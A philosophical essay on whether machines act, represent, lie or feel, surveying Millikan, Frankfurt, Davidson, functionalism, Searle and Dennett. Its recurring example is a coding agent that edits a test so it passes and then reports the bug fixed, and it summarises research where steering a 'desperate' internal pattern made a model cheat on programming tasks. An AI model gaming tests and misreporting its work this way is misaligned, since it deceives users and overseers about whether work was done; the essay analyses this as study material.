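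She counts an output as behaviour only under a description that gives it a biological purpose. A biological purpose is, roughly, a useful effect that occurred often enough in a species' past to help explain why the mechanism behind it still exists. Amos's running is behaviour when described as running away from a predator, but not as running towards London, because only escaping predators helped Amos's ancestors survive. The knee jerk has no such effect as far as anyone knows, so she excludes it. Learning can also create purposes. If your smile reinforces my blinking, my blinks acquire the purpose of making you smile, even if I never think of it.

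There are also endless true descriptions of what the coding agent did. It printed some tokens, changed a file, made a test pass and left a bug in place. If training selected outputs because they made tests pass, then "made the test pass" describes the selected effect. The bug, like the broom, was not part of that effect. On this reading, the agent did what its training had favoured, and the edit failed only by the standard of the person who wanted a working program.

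Millikan's definition refers to the history of a species, so we have to extend it to cover a network. Her example of learned blinking depends on a learning system that evolved, whereas people designed gradient descent. I see no strong reason to refuse the extension, since a thermostat also gets its purpose from people. Outputs without a suitable history, such as a trick that an agent produces for the first time, are a harder problem. Her best reply is to describe such outputs more generally. Amos may never have run from this cat across this floor, but his ancestors ran from predators.

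Millikan holds that a system with a purpose has a goal in mind only if it achieves its purposes by making and using inner representations, something like maps of its surroundings and its goals. These can be much simpler than human beliefs. A honeybee's dance indicates where nectar is and also directs other bees there, without separating the fact from the instruction. Millikan thinks the signal in a frog's optic nerve that makes it snap at a fly also combines the two, so neither "there's a fly" nor "snap now" alone captures its meaning. If a thermostat's strip represents anything, it probably does so in this undivided way, and McCarthy's sentence "the room is too cold" attributes too much structure to it.

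McGinn, in *Behavior*, agrees that behaviour needs an aim but takes aims to be mental. He concludes that a robot without feelings would not be behaving even if it moved exactly as a person does. He gives no argument for this, and Millikan's blinking eye is a reason to doubt it, because a blink can serve to keep out sand without anyone thinking of sand. McGinn would not count the blink as behaviour. He thinks we withhold the word from reflexes because they are not open to social evaluation. The coding agent does fairly well by that test, since people readily call its edit cheating.

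### Guidance and reasons

For Frankfurt, whether a movement is an action depends on whether the agent guides it while it is happening, not on how it came about. A driver coasting downhill may do nothing for a minute because he is satisfied with the car's speed and direction, but he is still guiding the car, since he is ready to brake or steer if necessary. When a person's pupils widen in dim light, the adjustment serves a purpose, but a mechanism in the person guides it and the person does not.

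Frankfurt also thought that the contrast between acting and being moved applies to spiders. A spider does something when it walks, but not when a boy uses strings to move its legs in the same pattern. He concluded that an account of action can't depend on higher faculties that spiders lack. His argument directly challenges Donald Davidson's view that an action is something a person does intentionally, for a reason.

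On Davidson's account, a reason consists of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. For example, someone opens a window because she wants fresh air and thinks that opening it will let some in. Ludwig notes that such an explanation gives the cause of what she did and also shows what there was to be said for it from her point of view. But in another example of Davidson's, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and realises that he could let go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't do it on purpose. A defender of Davidson therefore has to specify how a desire and belief must cause a movement for it to count as done on purpose, and philosophers disagree on how to do this.

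We can accept both Frankfurt's spider and Davidson's appeal to reasons if we allow for different levels of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes involuntary behaviour, goal-directed activity like the spider's, and intentional action. On this view, an agent may do something without doing it for a reason.

If guidance required only correction, a thermostat would guide the room's temperature, because it corrects departures from its setting. Frankfurt's pupil example is meant to rule this out by showing that the correction must belong to the whole agent, not to a mechanism in it. A thermostat is little more than its mechanism. The coding agent, which runs the tests, reads the results and changes its next command accordingly, is a better candidate. An observer could check how much it guides its output by making the test file read-only. If the agent then looks for another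 way to get a pass, it was guiding its output towards passing the test, but if it only repeats the same command, it was not guiding much.

Davidson's standard is harder to apply. It requires the agent to have states that combine as beliefs and desires do and that caused the edit in the right way. Saying that the agent edited the test because it wanted a pass and thought the edit would produce one doesn't show that it has such states, since we can also say that a thermostat switched on the heating because it wanted the room to be comfortable and thought it was too cold. Elizabeth Anscombe, another philosopher of action, proposed that an action is intentional if the agent can answer the question "Why?" from its own point of view. This is a poor test for a language model, which can produce a fluent answer even if that answer has nothing to do with what caused the output.

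Wong calls approaches like these architectural, because they start from clear cases of agents and look for the inner organisation that makes them agents. Some theorists look for reason, others for control by a central nervous system, and others for life. Some in the last group hold that an agent's goals must come from the need to keep itself alive, which makes the difference between the hen and the incubator a condition on agency. An ordinary coding agent fails that condition because it doesn't need to pass tests to keep itself in existence. But the condition also faces Wong's general objection that architectural approaches favour the organisation of agents we already know.

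In behavioural approaches, the test is whether what the system does requires an observer to treat it as an agent. Their weakness is that people see agency too easily. In a 1944 experiment, participants saw it in moving geometric shapes. Wong concludes that neither approach is enough, using ChatGPT as an example. ChatGPT converses almost like a person and was shaped partly by reinforcement learning, but Wong reports that researchers remained unconvinced, partly because it did poorly on the abstract visual puzzles of a test called ARC.

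That part of the case no longer holds, because later models did far better on the first version of the test. The puzzles were never good evidence about action anyway, since a spider acts but would fail all of them. Wong's other reason for doubt has held up better. Researchers do not understand how the trained network produces the abilities they observe.

### Which thing is the doer

Guidance, reasons and learning all have to belong to something. "The agent" could mean the trained network, one running copy of it, the network together with its tools, or the character that appears as "I" in the messages. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, argues that people skip the choice among these meanings. "Artificial intelligence" began as the name of a research programme, and people only later began to speak of "an AI" that wants or fears things. A chatbot may combine a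 model, a temporary process that runs it, a database, a scheduler and several tools. Khadangi suspects that the unity users perceive belongs mainly to the interface.

Khadangi compares this to Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and asks where the university is. The comparison can also support the other side. The visitor was wrong to expect another building, but the university exists, and it awards degrees. A collection of parts can do things if it is organised in the right way. Khadangi's main target is consciousness, which may well need a more unified subject than action does. Khadangi also grants that "I" in a model's output can successfully refer to a service or a session. The argument therefore shows that someone who says "it lied about the test" should be able to say what "it" is, but not that nothing edited the test.

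Suppose that the closing message, "the bug is fixed", is a lie only if whatever sent it represented the bug as unfixed and sent the message in order to mislead. By that definition, the trained network didn't lie. Its weights contain no information about this bug. They are the same before and after the test fails, and a developer may be using them for thousands of other tasks at that moment. The weights may give the network a lasting tendency to produce false reports, and we do call people dishonest because of their tendencies. But having such a tendency is different from telling a lie, just as a dishonest person isn't lying while asleep.

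A running copy is a more promising candidate because it processes the record of this task, including the failed test and the edit. Some internal state could therefore represent the bug as unrepaired while the network produces the closing message. If such a state exists and helps produce the message in the right way, "it lied" could be true. If the network's computations no longer represented the failure, the message would be an error.

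It is hard to say what counts as one copy. A service can run the network on one computer for the edit and on another for the closing message. If a copy is a process on a particular computer, the copy that edited the test may have stopped running before another sent the message. We could instead identify a copy by its record, wherever the computing happens, but anyone can duplicate a record. In experiments on several families of openly available models, Khadangi found that a live state and a copied one behaved identically when the random choices matched. Two copies could therefore continue from the same edit, and nothing in their behaviour would reveal which was the original. Still, there was only one run before the duplication, and we can say what that run did.

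"It edited the test" is most clearly true of the network together with its tools. The network produced a command as text, and other software changed the file. Needing tools doesn't disqualify the network, since a person also needs a hand to open a window, but the software determines whether the command has any effect. Including the tools can also change whether the closing message counts as a lie. Some agent software shortens a long record to make room for new text. Suppose it drops the failed test and the edit before the network writes its closing message. The network then has no information that the bug remains, although that information is still in a log on the disk. This is like a company whose press officer honestly denies a fault that the engineers have reported. Some people would say that the company lied, and others that it only failed to pass on what it knew. If nobody designed the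 system to use the log in writing its reports, the second description seems better to me.

An output might instead be something the character does. On a role-play view, the network produces the words of a helpful assistant much as an actor produces the words of Iago. When Iago lies to Othello, the actor isn't lying to anyone. If the agent's earlier text includes a plan to change the test and conceal it, the assistant character is lying, regardless of what is happening in the network. If the text contains no such plan, there may be no fact about whether the character is lying or mistaken, just as there is no fact about details of Iago's life that the play leaves open.

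The role-play view explains how a model can describe a childhood it never had without supposing that the network believes the description. It is less helpful about the agent's edit to the test file, which was a real act, just as an actor who plays a thief and really takes a spectator's wallet has stolen it. The comparison also assumes a performer who has aims of its own and knows it is acting. A sceptic about machine minds should therefore be as reluctant to say that a network literally plays a role as to say that it literally lies, so "role play" may be another as-if attribution.

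Khadangi reports that Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street defend the view that minds can exist at the level of the character, while Jonathan Simon argues that if a language model were conscious, its experience would belong to the computations underneath. Whether an output counts as the system's action depends a lot on how stable the character is. If the same aims guide the output across many tasks and differently worded prompts, "the character" may simply be a name for how the running system is organised. The character explains much less if a slightly different prompt replaces it with one that has opposite aims.

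Someone who says that the agent edited the test and then lied about it needs a single thing that could have done both. The weights contain no information about the bug, and the character, taken as a figure in a story, can't change a file. The best candidate is the whole run, meaning the network's computations on this task together with the record and tools that connect them. The run produced the edit, and something in it may have represented the bug as unrepaired. The altered file and the closing message can't show whether anything did, because that depends on the run's internal states.

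## Describing a machine by what its states do

Checking whether the coding agent's run represented the bug as unrepaired requires knowing what makes an internal state a representation, a want or an emotion. Functionalists answer that it depends on what the state does. An attempt by three scientists to define purpose without internal states helps show why functionalists needed them.

### Purpose seen from outside

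*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defined behaviour as "any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings". According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell arrived.

The definition covers any object, so a log floating beside the beetle in the current is also behaving. The three scientists accepted that such a broad term is not much use until it is divided up, so they classified behaviour by its energy, its goal, and its use of feedback and prediction.

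Behaviour is active if the object is the source of the energy, and passive otherwise. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which only controls energy that stays in the air around it. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to something else. A homing torpedo's behaviour is purposeful in this sense, but a clock's is not, even though people use clocks for a purpose, because its movement is not directed towards any final condition.

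Purposeful behaviour uses feedback if signals from the goal correct it along the way, as when the torpedo steers. A frog's snap at a fly does not use feedback, because it is too fast for the frog's eyes to correct. Some feedback behaviour is also predictive. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba only follows whatever it is reacting to.

None of these classes requires life or a mind. A thermostat and its furnace together are active, purposeful and guided by feedback, but they predict nothing. The coding agent also belongs in the feedback class. If it corrects its course using test results, then its goal in this sense is to pass the tests, and a working program is its goal only to the extent that the tests distinguish working programs from broken ones.

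In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor rejected almost all of this, including the definition of behaviour, the criteria for purpose and the claim that a system may reach a final condition. He also remarked that people don't need to watch their own behaviour to find out what their purpose is. Rosenblueth and Wiener stood by their position in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. The phrase "may be interpreted" is an obvious weak point. A wind-up toy car runs on energy stored in its spring and ends up against a wall, so an observer could interpret its trip as directed at the wall. Their feedback criterion does exclude the car, because it carries on in the same direction if someone moves the wall, whereas a torpedo turns when its target turns.

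The criterion has more trouble with goals that don't exist. If Fred walks to the kitchen for a beer, he has a purpose even if the fridge is empty. No signals can reach him from a beer that isn't there, so something inside him has to stand for it. The 1943 paper deliberately ignored the internal organisation of objects, and called the study of it "functional". Philosophers later used that word differently, for descriptions of inner states that leave open what those states are made of.

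### A drinks machine with two states

In 1967 Hilary Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, like a state of an abstract computer. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* illustrates the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. The machine accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents) and has two internal states, S1 and S2.

| Coin inserted | If the machine is in S1 | If the machine is in S2 |
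|---|---|---|
| Nickel | No output; go to S2 | Coke; go to S1 |
| Dime | Coke; stay in S1 | Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

A customer who inserts a nickel gets nothing, but the machine moves from S1 to S2. A second nickel produces a Coke and returns the machine to S1. If the second coin is a dime, the customer also gets a nickel in change.

This is all we know about S1 and S2. S2 is the state the machine enters when it gets a nickel in S1, and in which another nickel makes it produce a Coke and return to S1. We can't define either state without mentioning the other. S2 might be the position of a gear in one machine and an electrical charge in another.

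*What Is Functionalism?* (Block, 2007) adds that functionalists take such states to be real causes of behaviour, whereas Gilbert Ryle compared mental states to brittleness, which he took to be merely the fact that something breaks easily. Functionalists can also account for Gene, who goes out without a coat, because they can define his belief partly by how it combines with his enjoyment of singing in the rain.

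To give a crude picture of the theory, Block suggests calling S1 "dime-desire" and S2 "nickel-desire", though he adds that no functionalist thinks a Coke machine desires anything. Calling S2 "wanting five more cents" helps us remember that another nickel will produce a Coke, but that was already in the table. "Owing the customer five cents" would fit the table equally well.

"Wanting" also suggests connections that the table lacks. A person who wants five more cents may search her pockets, ask a friend or decide she isn't thirsty, while the machine stays in S2 until a coin arrives. Functionalists make their claim about far more complicated systems. They think a state with enough of the connections that wanting has in a person would be a want. Calling it a want would then be a short way of stating those connections.

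Other functionalists start from a psychological theory instead of a machine table. Block's toy theory is that skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. To define pain without using any mental words, we replace "pain" and "worry" with variables:

*x* is in pain if and only if ∃F₁∃F₂ [skin damage causes F₁; F₁ causes "ouch" and F₂; F₂ causes brow wrinkling; and *x* has F₁]

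The symbol ∃ means "there is". The formula is true if there are two states with these causes and effects and *x* is in the first. Philosophers call this method of definition Ramsey's method. Block points out that someone could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a brow and a recorded "ouch" that met the definition but felt no pain.

Functionalists can say the problem lies in the toy theory and ask for a better one, but then they have to say which. Some take the role of pain from common sense, and others from scientific psychology. The choice matters because a machine could have a state that fills the whole common-sense role of pain but lacks features that psychologists have discovered.

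### Two meanings of "function"

In the drinks machine, a state's function is just its place among causes and effects. People usually use the word "function" more narrowly. The heart, for example, pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function.

In Robert Cummins's 1975 account, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole. Block's example is a refrigerator factory, which we explain by describing what each assembly line can do and how the lines fit together. The heart's thumping contributes nothing to the circulation of blood, so it has no function relative to that capacity. But it does contribute to a doctor's ability to diagnose heart disease, so in this account whether the thumping has a function depends on which capacity we want to explain.

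Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan instead identify a thing's function by its history. On their view, a stopped heart still has the function of pumping, because pumping explains why animals have hearts.

These accounts can disagree about the agent that edits the test. Suppose the agent now does this for the first time, having never made such an edit in training. The edit has a function in Cummins's sense because it contributes to the agent's capacity to get passes, but it has no function in the historical sense, at least when described this specifically.

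Now suppose that training often rewarded such edits, but the agent's current user ignores the tests and reads the program. The edit still has the historical function of making the tests pass. But passing no longer helps the agent get its work accepted, so the edit has no function relative to that capacity.

The user may say that the agent malfunctioned. On Cummins's account, she can say that the edit contributes nothing to her team's capacity to produce working programs, but on the historical account the agent did what its training selected. A claim that a state in a model "functions to" do something therefore needs evidence about the present system on Cummins's account and about the model's training on the historical one.

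### McCarthy's case for ascribing beliefs

McCarthy thought that ascribing three beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but unnecessary. He discussed the example because such a simple case makes clear what ascribing a belief involves. The ascription is also modestly useful because thermostats can measure temperature in many ways, and the same description in terms of beliefs applies whichever mechanism they use.

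He thinks ascribing beliefs and goals to something is most useful when we know little about how it works inside. It can help even when we have a program's complete listing, because we usually can't observe what state the program is in at a given moment, and a full simulation of it and its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. A statement about its beliefs and goals may also cover more situations than any finite number of simulations. A programmer can sometimes find a fault by working out which false belief the program must have and then looking for where it is stored.

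McCarthy reasoned this way about his own heating when it was too hot upstairs. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither did, and the actual fault was that the downstairs controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but "couldn't" because a valve was stuck.

McCarthy also set conditions for a good ascription of beliefs. The beliefs should include obvious consequences of one another, change sensibly as observations come in and be as consistent as possible. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two ascriptions explain a machine equally well, we should prefer the one with fewer beliefs, so we ascribe none to a stone. He compared the task to solving a cryptogram. We can't prove that a solution is the only one, but we almost never find two unless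 the message is very short.

A thermostat is so simple that more than one set of beliefs can fit it. McCarthy offers a second set, about what the temperature is and what it should be, and says it isn't clear which set is better. This is a reason to treat the thermostat's beliefs as an as-if attribution.

McCarthy wanted a machine's assertions to be among its beliefs unless we ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. So when the coding agent wrote that the bug was fixed, either it believed this or it had such a goal. If it believed, in the ordinary sense, that the program now worked, it is hard to see why it edited the test. If it was lying, we would expect related behaviour elsewhere, such as hiding the edit when asked about it. A simpler ascription is that the agent treats a bug as fixed whenever the tests pass, which would explain both the edit and the message. An observer could compare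 these ascriptions by asking the agent what it changed, or by giving it a second set of tests that it can't edit.

This resembles Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the method of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. But McCarthy preferred to define beliefs by a machine's internal structure, because one mental state can keep another from showing in behaviour, as when someone thinks you are thick-headed but is too polite to say so.

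Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes John Searle calling the claim about thermostats his favourite among the exaggerated claims people have made for computers. Searle and others also argued against the claim, and their arguments apply to functional descriptions in general.

### Whether such descriptions come too cheaply

Putnam later rejected his own theory. In 1988 he argued that any ordinary physical object can count as having whatever functional organisation we like. Searle made a similar point by suggesting that the wall behind him was running a word-processing program.

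A wall's molecules are arranged one way at noon, another way at 12:01 and a third way at 12:02. If we call the first and third arrangements S1 and the second S2, the wall has gone from S1 to S2 and back, as the drinks machine does when it receives two nickels. If that were enough for the wall to have the machine's states, the wall would have wanted five more cents at 12:01.

But the table has four entries, and this history corresponds to only two of them. Block insists that the entries describe what a system *would* do with a different input or in a different state. If the customer had followed the nickel with a dime, the machine would have produced a Coke and a nickel. Nothing about the wall makes a matching claim true of it. Functionalists also typically specify inputs and outputs in physical terms, and the wall doesn't accept coins or dispense drinks.

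Putnam thought that requiring real inputs and outputs would not save functionalism. By the same relabelling, anything with the right inputs and outputs could then count as having the right inner states, and functionalism would amount to behaviourism. This reply still leaves out what would happen if an inner state were different. Researchers can test that in a neural network by changing one internal state, leaving the prompt alone and seeing whether the output changes as their description predicts.

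Functional descriptions involve some choice. Block allows that whoever picks out a system also decides which signals count as its inputs and outputs. A test result is an internal event if we count the coding agent's tools as part of the agent, and an input if we don't. Both descriptions can be true, but they attribute states to different systems.

### Filling the role without a mind

Block doubts that having the functional organisation of a person guarantees having a mind. He imagines giving each of a billion people in China a two-way radio and one simple task, corresponding to one entry in a table that describes you. Satellites display the system's current state to everyone. When the display shows a certain letter and a certain signal arrives from an artificial body, one citizen presses a button that helps control the body and changes the display. For an hour, the system has the same functional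 organisation as you, but Block doubts that it has any mental states, and especially that it feels anything.

Block doesn't see why the nation's slowness would matter, since we might meet intelligent creatures whose conversations we could follow only with time-lapse photography. Putnam had stipulated that nothing that feels pain has parts that could each feel pain, so that a swarm of bees wouldn't count as a single subject of pain. Block answers by imagining tiny people who fly spaceships that imitate our elementary particles. If such ships gradually replaced the matter in your body, your nerves would work as before, and he sees no reason to think you would stop feeling pain.

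Functionalists can also accept that the nation would have a mind, although no citizen would share it. They can argue that a lump of grey tissue does not look capable of feeling either. Block replies that we know from our own case that brains can have feelings, but we have no such knowledge about the nation. He adds that its organisers designed it to imitate you, so its design explains its screams better than pain does. Similarly, when a language model produces the words of someone in distress, its training on human writing may explain them.

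The example is less of a problem for functional accounts of belief. For an hour the nation would steer its body around furniture and answer questions about the room, so it is not very strange to say that it has information about where the furniture is. Someone could conclude that functional organisation is enough for belief but not for pain.

Block argues more generally that no version of functionalism avoids both liberalism and chauvinism, as he calls them. If functionalists describe the role of a mental state loosely, they include things that have no minds, which is liberalism. If they add details of human psychology to exclude those things, they risk also excluding creatures that have minds but work differently, which is chauvinism. This is a reason to doubt that functional organisation is all there is to having a mind, but it doesn't give us another way to decide whether a particular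 machine has one.

### Symbols without understanding

Searle's best-known objection, from 1980, is about understanding. He pictures himself in a room with boxes of Chinese characters, which he can't read, and an English rulebook. Notes in Chinese arrive through a slot. He looks up their shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. Readers outside see sensible replies from someone who knows Chinese. Searle says he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and that he doesn't understand a word. He concludes that no program is enough for understanding.

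The example needs little change to fit a language model. The rulebook would contain the network's weights and instructions for the arithmetic, and someone with an enormous amount of time could work out each token by hand without knowing what any of it meant.

Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of the system, doing the work of a processor, and that the understanding, if there is any, belongs to the whole, including the rulebook and his notes. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and work outside the room. The whole system would then be inside him, he says, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this assumes that he would understand anything a system inside him understood, which his critics deny.

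Other critics suggest putting the room inside a robot with cameras and motors, so that the character for "tree" has some connection with trees. Searle replies that the camera signals would only give him more symbols to match. He is right about himself, but again this does not settle whether the robot understands anything.

His argument is stronger as support for a narrower claim, that rules for handling shapes do not determine what the shapes are about. If we replaced the coins and drinks in Block's table with meaningless marks, the same pattern could describe a turnstile or a board game. But a functional description can include more than marks. Block's table mentions actual coins, and Dretske and Millikan add a history that connects a state with what it represents. The coding agent has connections of this kind with the files it reads and changes. A language model that prints the word "tree"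 may be connected to trees only through what people have written about them.

### What "functional" adds to "emotion"

AI researchers have begun to put the word "functional" in front of mental terms. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) compares three papers on language models, one on functional emotions, one on functional pleasure and pain, and one on a functional welfare axis.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes an "emotion vector" for each of 171 emotion words, a pattern of internal activity characteristic of that emotion. To find the vectors, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each word about a character with that emotion, without using the word itself. They recorded the network's activity on these stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average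 across emotions.

The researchers then strengthened or weakened these patterns while the model was running, which they call steering. They had the model choose between pairs of activities and scored each activity by how often the model favoured it, on a scale like the one used to rank chess players. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

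They also gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary of the research, describes one run in which the "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failure and subsided once a cheating solution passed the tests. Steering with "desperate" increased cheating, and steering with "calm" reduced it. In some cases the extra cheating came with composed, methodical text, so the pattern does more than add emotional wording. The experiments also provide evidence of what the model would have done if the pattern had been different, and there is no such evidence for Searle's wall.

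The paper defines functional emotions as "patterns of expression and behavior modeled after humans under the influence of an emotion", where internal representations of emotion concepts help produce the patterns. It adds that they may work quite differently from human emotions and do not imply any subjective experience. So it claims that the model behaves in certain ways and that identifiable internal states help cause this behavior, but it takes no position on whether the model is desperate in the way a person can be.

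A functionalist would usually go further and say that if desperation is whatever fills a certain role, then a state that fills the role is desperation, and "functional" adds nothing. The summary also uses the word in a weaker sense, calling the representations functional "in that they influence the model's behavior". Very many states in a network influence its behavior, but a state fills the role of desperation only if it has the particular causes and effects that desperation has.

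Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, judge Claude by this more demanding standard. They think an emotion has to interpret a situation depending on context and then reorganise how the system processes what follows, though it doesn't require a body or conscious feeling. Fear, for example, narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and it lasts for a while. They find partial support for the first requirement. On the second, they argue that the vectors merely influence the output as any feature of the context does. They conclude that this "falls short of functional emotion in any scientifically meaningful sense".

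One of Goldenberg and Gross's reasons is that attention cannot narrow because each pass through the network has a fixed structure. This doesn't follow, because the earlier text that a language model draws on most depends on its current activity. Researchers could measure whether steering with the "desperate" vector narrows the model's attention. Goldenberg and Gross's argument about duration is stronger. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, including a fictional character's, and they found no persistent emotional state belonging to the assistant. They suggest that the model may instead retrieve the relevant emotion from earlier text whenever it needs it, and they leave open whether this difference matters.

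The two groups disagree partly about whether common sense or scientific psychology should define an emotion's role. In the common-sense theory, repeated failure makes people desperate and desperate people cut corners, and the steering results fit this. Goldenberg and Gross's theory also includes attention, speed and duration, and the evidence on these is missing or unfavourable.

Even a complete match would not settle whether the model feels anything. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) discusses the view that the vectors are evidence of what language models have imitated, not of consciousness. It also points out that any inference from the vectors to consciousness depends on computational functionalism, the assumption that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Someone who rejects this assumption because of Block's nation can still accept every steering result. If she also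 thinks that nobody can be desperate without feeling it, she can agree that "functional desperation" makes a model cheat more often but will deny that it is a kind of desperation.

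## Explaining a machine by beliefs and goals

A functionalist has to know a state's causes and effects to decide whether it is desperation, and these are hard to trace in a network with billions of weights. Daniel Dennett started from a method that doesn't require tracing them. We routinely predict what other people will do by working out what they believe and want, although we know almost nothing about their nerve cells, and he saw no reason why this should work only on people.

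### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett distinguished three strategies, or stances, for predicting how a thing will behave. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics and what she knows about the thing's materials. From the design stance, she assumes it will work as its makers intended. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, she treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly.

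All three methods are possible with a chess program, but following the current through its transistors would take longer than the game, and reading its code would be slow too. A human opponent therefore usually assumes that the program wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. Dennett thinks this method can usually rule out only about 90% of the legal moves, which would leave three or four out of 35.

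The intentional stance is even more tempting for the coding agent that edits its test. The developers wrote the training procedure but not the trained network's way of handling bugs, so an observer who wants to use the design stance has no design to consult.

But a convenient description isn't necessarily true. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined beings who could predict everything we do from physics alone, without needing to attribute beliefs to us. Dennett answered that they would miss something real. They could predict each movement of a woman's fingers as she orders shares by phone, but they wouldn't see that she would have ordered the same shares by email if the phone had been dead.

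### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to explain what these beings would be missing. His example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Along each row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars. The program that prints it randomly prints some dots in the wrong color.

Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and a list of exceptions is usually shorter. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of the 900 dots, so if nine dots are wrong, the list takes about 90 bits, and the rule adds a little more. With enough random dots, the list of exceptions is so long that the rule saves nothing. Dennett is then reluctant to say that the bars are still there, even though the same program printed the picture.

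He concludes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is "more efficient than the bit map", even if no one ever thinks of that description. The description doesn't have to be the shortest, so the same data can contain several real patterns. He thinks descriptions in terms of beliefs and desires compress behaviour in this way.

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. An object's centre of gravity is a point, not one of its parts. Two critics objected to the comparison for opposite reasons. The philosopher Peter Smith thought centres of gravity were useful fictions, while Fred Dretske thought they were obviously real. Dennett replies with another point, the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. This point is just as well defined, but it has no use in science. We should take centres of gravity seriously because they help us describe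 real forces, and he thinks we should take beliefs seriously for a similar reason. He calls his view mild realism. It lies between Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are structures in the brain, like formulae in an inner language, and Richard Rorty's view that the pattern exists only for the people who see it.

Dennett's standard is easy to meet. Suppose we have a log of the coding agent's last 500 commands. "It wants the tests to pass" and "after a failed test, it edits a file and runs the tests again" may well both be shorter than the log, even with a list of exceptions for each. Both patterns would then be real, but only the first involves a want. Compression alone therefore can't show that the agent has a goal rather than a habit. We would have to check which description still fits the agent's behavior in new situations.

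If two different sets of beliefs and goals predicted the agent equally well in every situation, Dennett would say there was no further fact about which set it really had. This is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that something in the agent's run either represented the bug as unrepaired or didn't.

### Intrinsic and as-if intentionality

John Searle thinks Dennett's approach leaves out the most important difference, which is between having a mental state and being described as if one had it. A thirsty man has a desire that is about water whether or not anybody interprets him that way. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality. A gardener who says her lawn is thirsty is only describing it as if it wanted water. Searle calls this as-if intentionality, and he holds that the lawn has no intentionality at all, not even a weaker kind. He argues that without this distinction we would have to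 credit everything with a mind, since even water running downhill behaves as if it were looking for the easiest way to the bottom.

Dennett can answer the point about water without accepting the distinction. Gravity and the slope already predict where the water will go, so adding a wish to reach the bottom doesn't make the prediction any easier.

Dennett's main reply is that nobody has intrinsic intentionality in Searle's sense. He imagines a drinks machine that accepts American quarters and is shipped to Panama, where a local coin puts it into the same internal state as a quarter did. The state could still mean "American quarter", in which case the machine is making a mistake, or it could now mean the local coin. Dennett thinks the answer depends on what people use the machine for, and that nothing inside the machine could settle it. He thinks the same is true of our own states, except that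 natural selection, rather than an engineer and an owner, determined what they are for.

Searle can reply that he knows what he is thirsty for, however he came to be thirsty. But this reply relies on the thirst being conscious, and Searle does think that intrinsic intentionality depends on consciousness. Anyone who separates belief from consciousness, as Grzankowski and colleagues do, has less reason to find the reply decisive. An experimenter also can't measure Searle's distinction, because a machine with only as-if wants could behave exactly like one with real wants. Dennett's approach is easier to test, and several research groups have turned it into a calculation.

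### Comparing a goal with its rivals

Suppose a robot can move in four directions, and an observer sees it take ten steps, each towards a charger. One hypothesis is that the robot has the goal of reaching the charger and gets each step right with probability 0.9. Another is that it moves at random, which gives each step probability 0.25. The ratio between the probabilities of all ten steps is:

(0.9 / 0.25)¹⁰ = 3.6¹⁰ ≈ 366,000

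According to Bayes' rule, the observer should multiply her earlier odds by this ratio. If she thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the robot moved, the odds are now about 366,000 to 1 in favour of the goal.

That is overwhelming evidence against random movement, but it doesn't show that the robot has a goal. An engineer might have stored the route in the robot's memory, and the robot might follow it without detecting the charger. If it follows the route correctly 90% of the time, this hypothesis also gives each step probability 0.9, so the ratio between the goal hypothesis and this one is 1. Watching a hundred more trips from the same starting point to the same charger would not change that ratio.

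Moving the charger would help distinguish the goal hypothesis from the stored-route hypothesis. Suppose that the first three steps towards the charger's new position all differ from the stored ones. At each step, the stored-route hypothesis gives the three other directions a total probability of 0.1, or about 0.033 each. If the robot heads for the new position, each step favours the goal hypothesis by a factor of 27, and three steps favour it by 27³, or 19,683. If the robot instead follows the old route to an empty corner, the steps favour the stored-route hypothesis by the same factors.

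The stored route fits so well only because the observer had a reason to suspect that particular route. There are 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible sequences of ten steps. If she had suspected only that the robot was following some stored sequence, with all of them equally likely, her hypothesis would have fitted any ten steps equally well, so it would have given the observed steps no more probability than random movement does.

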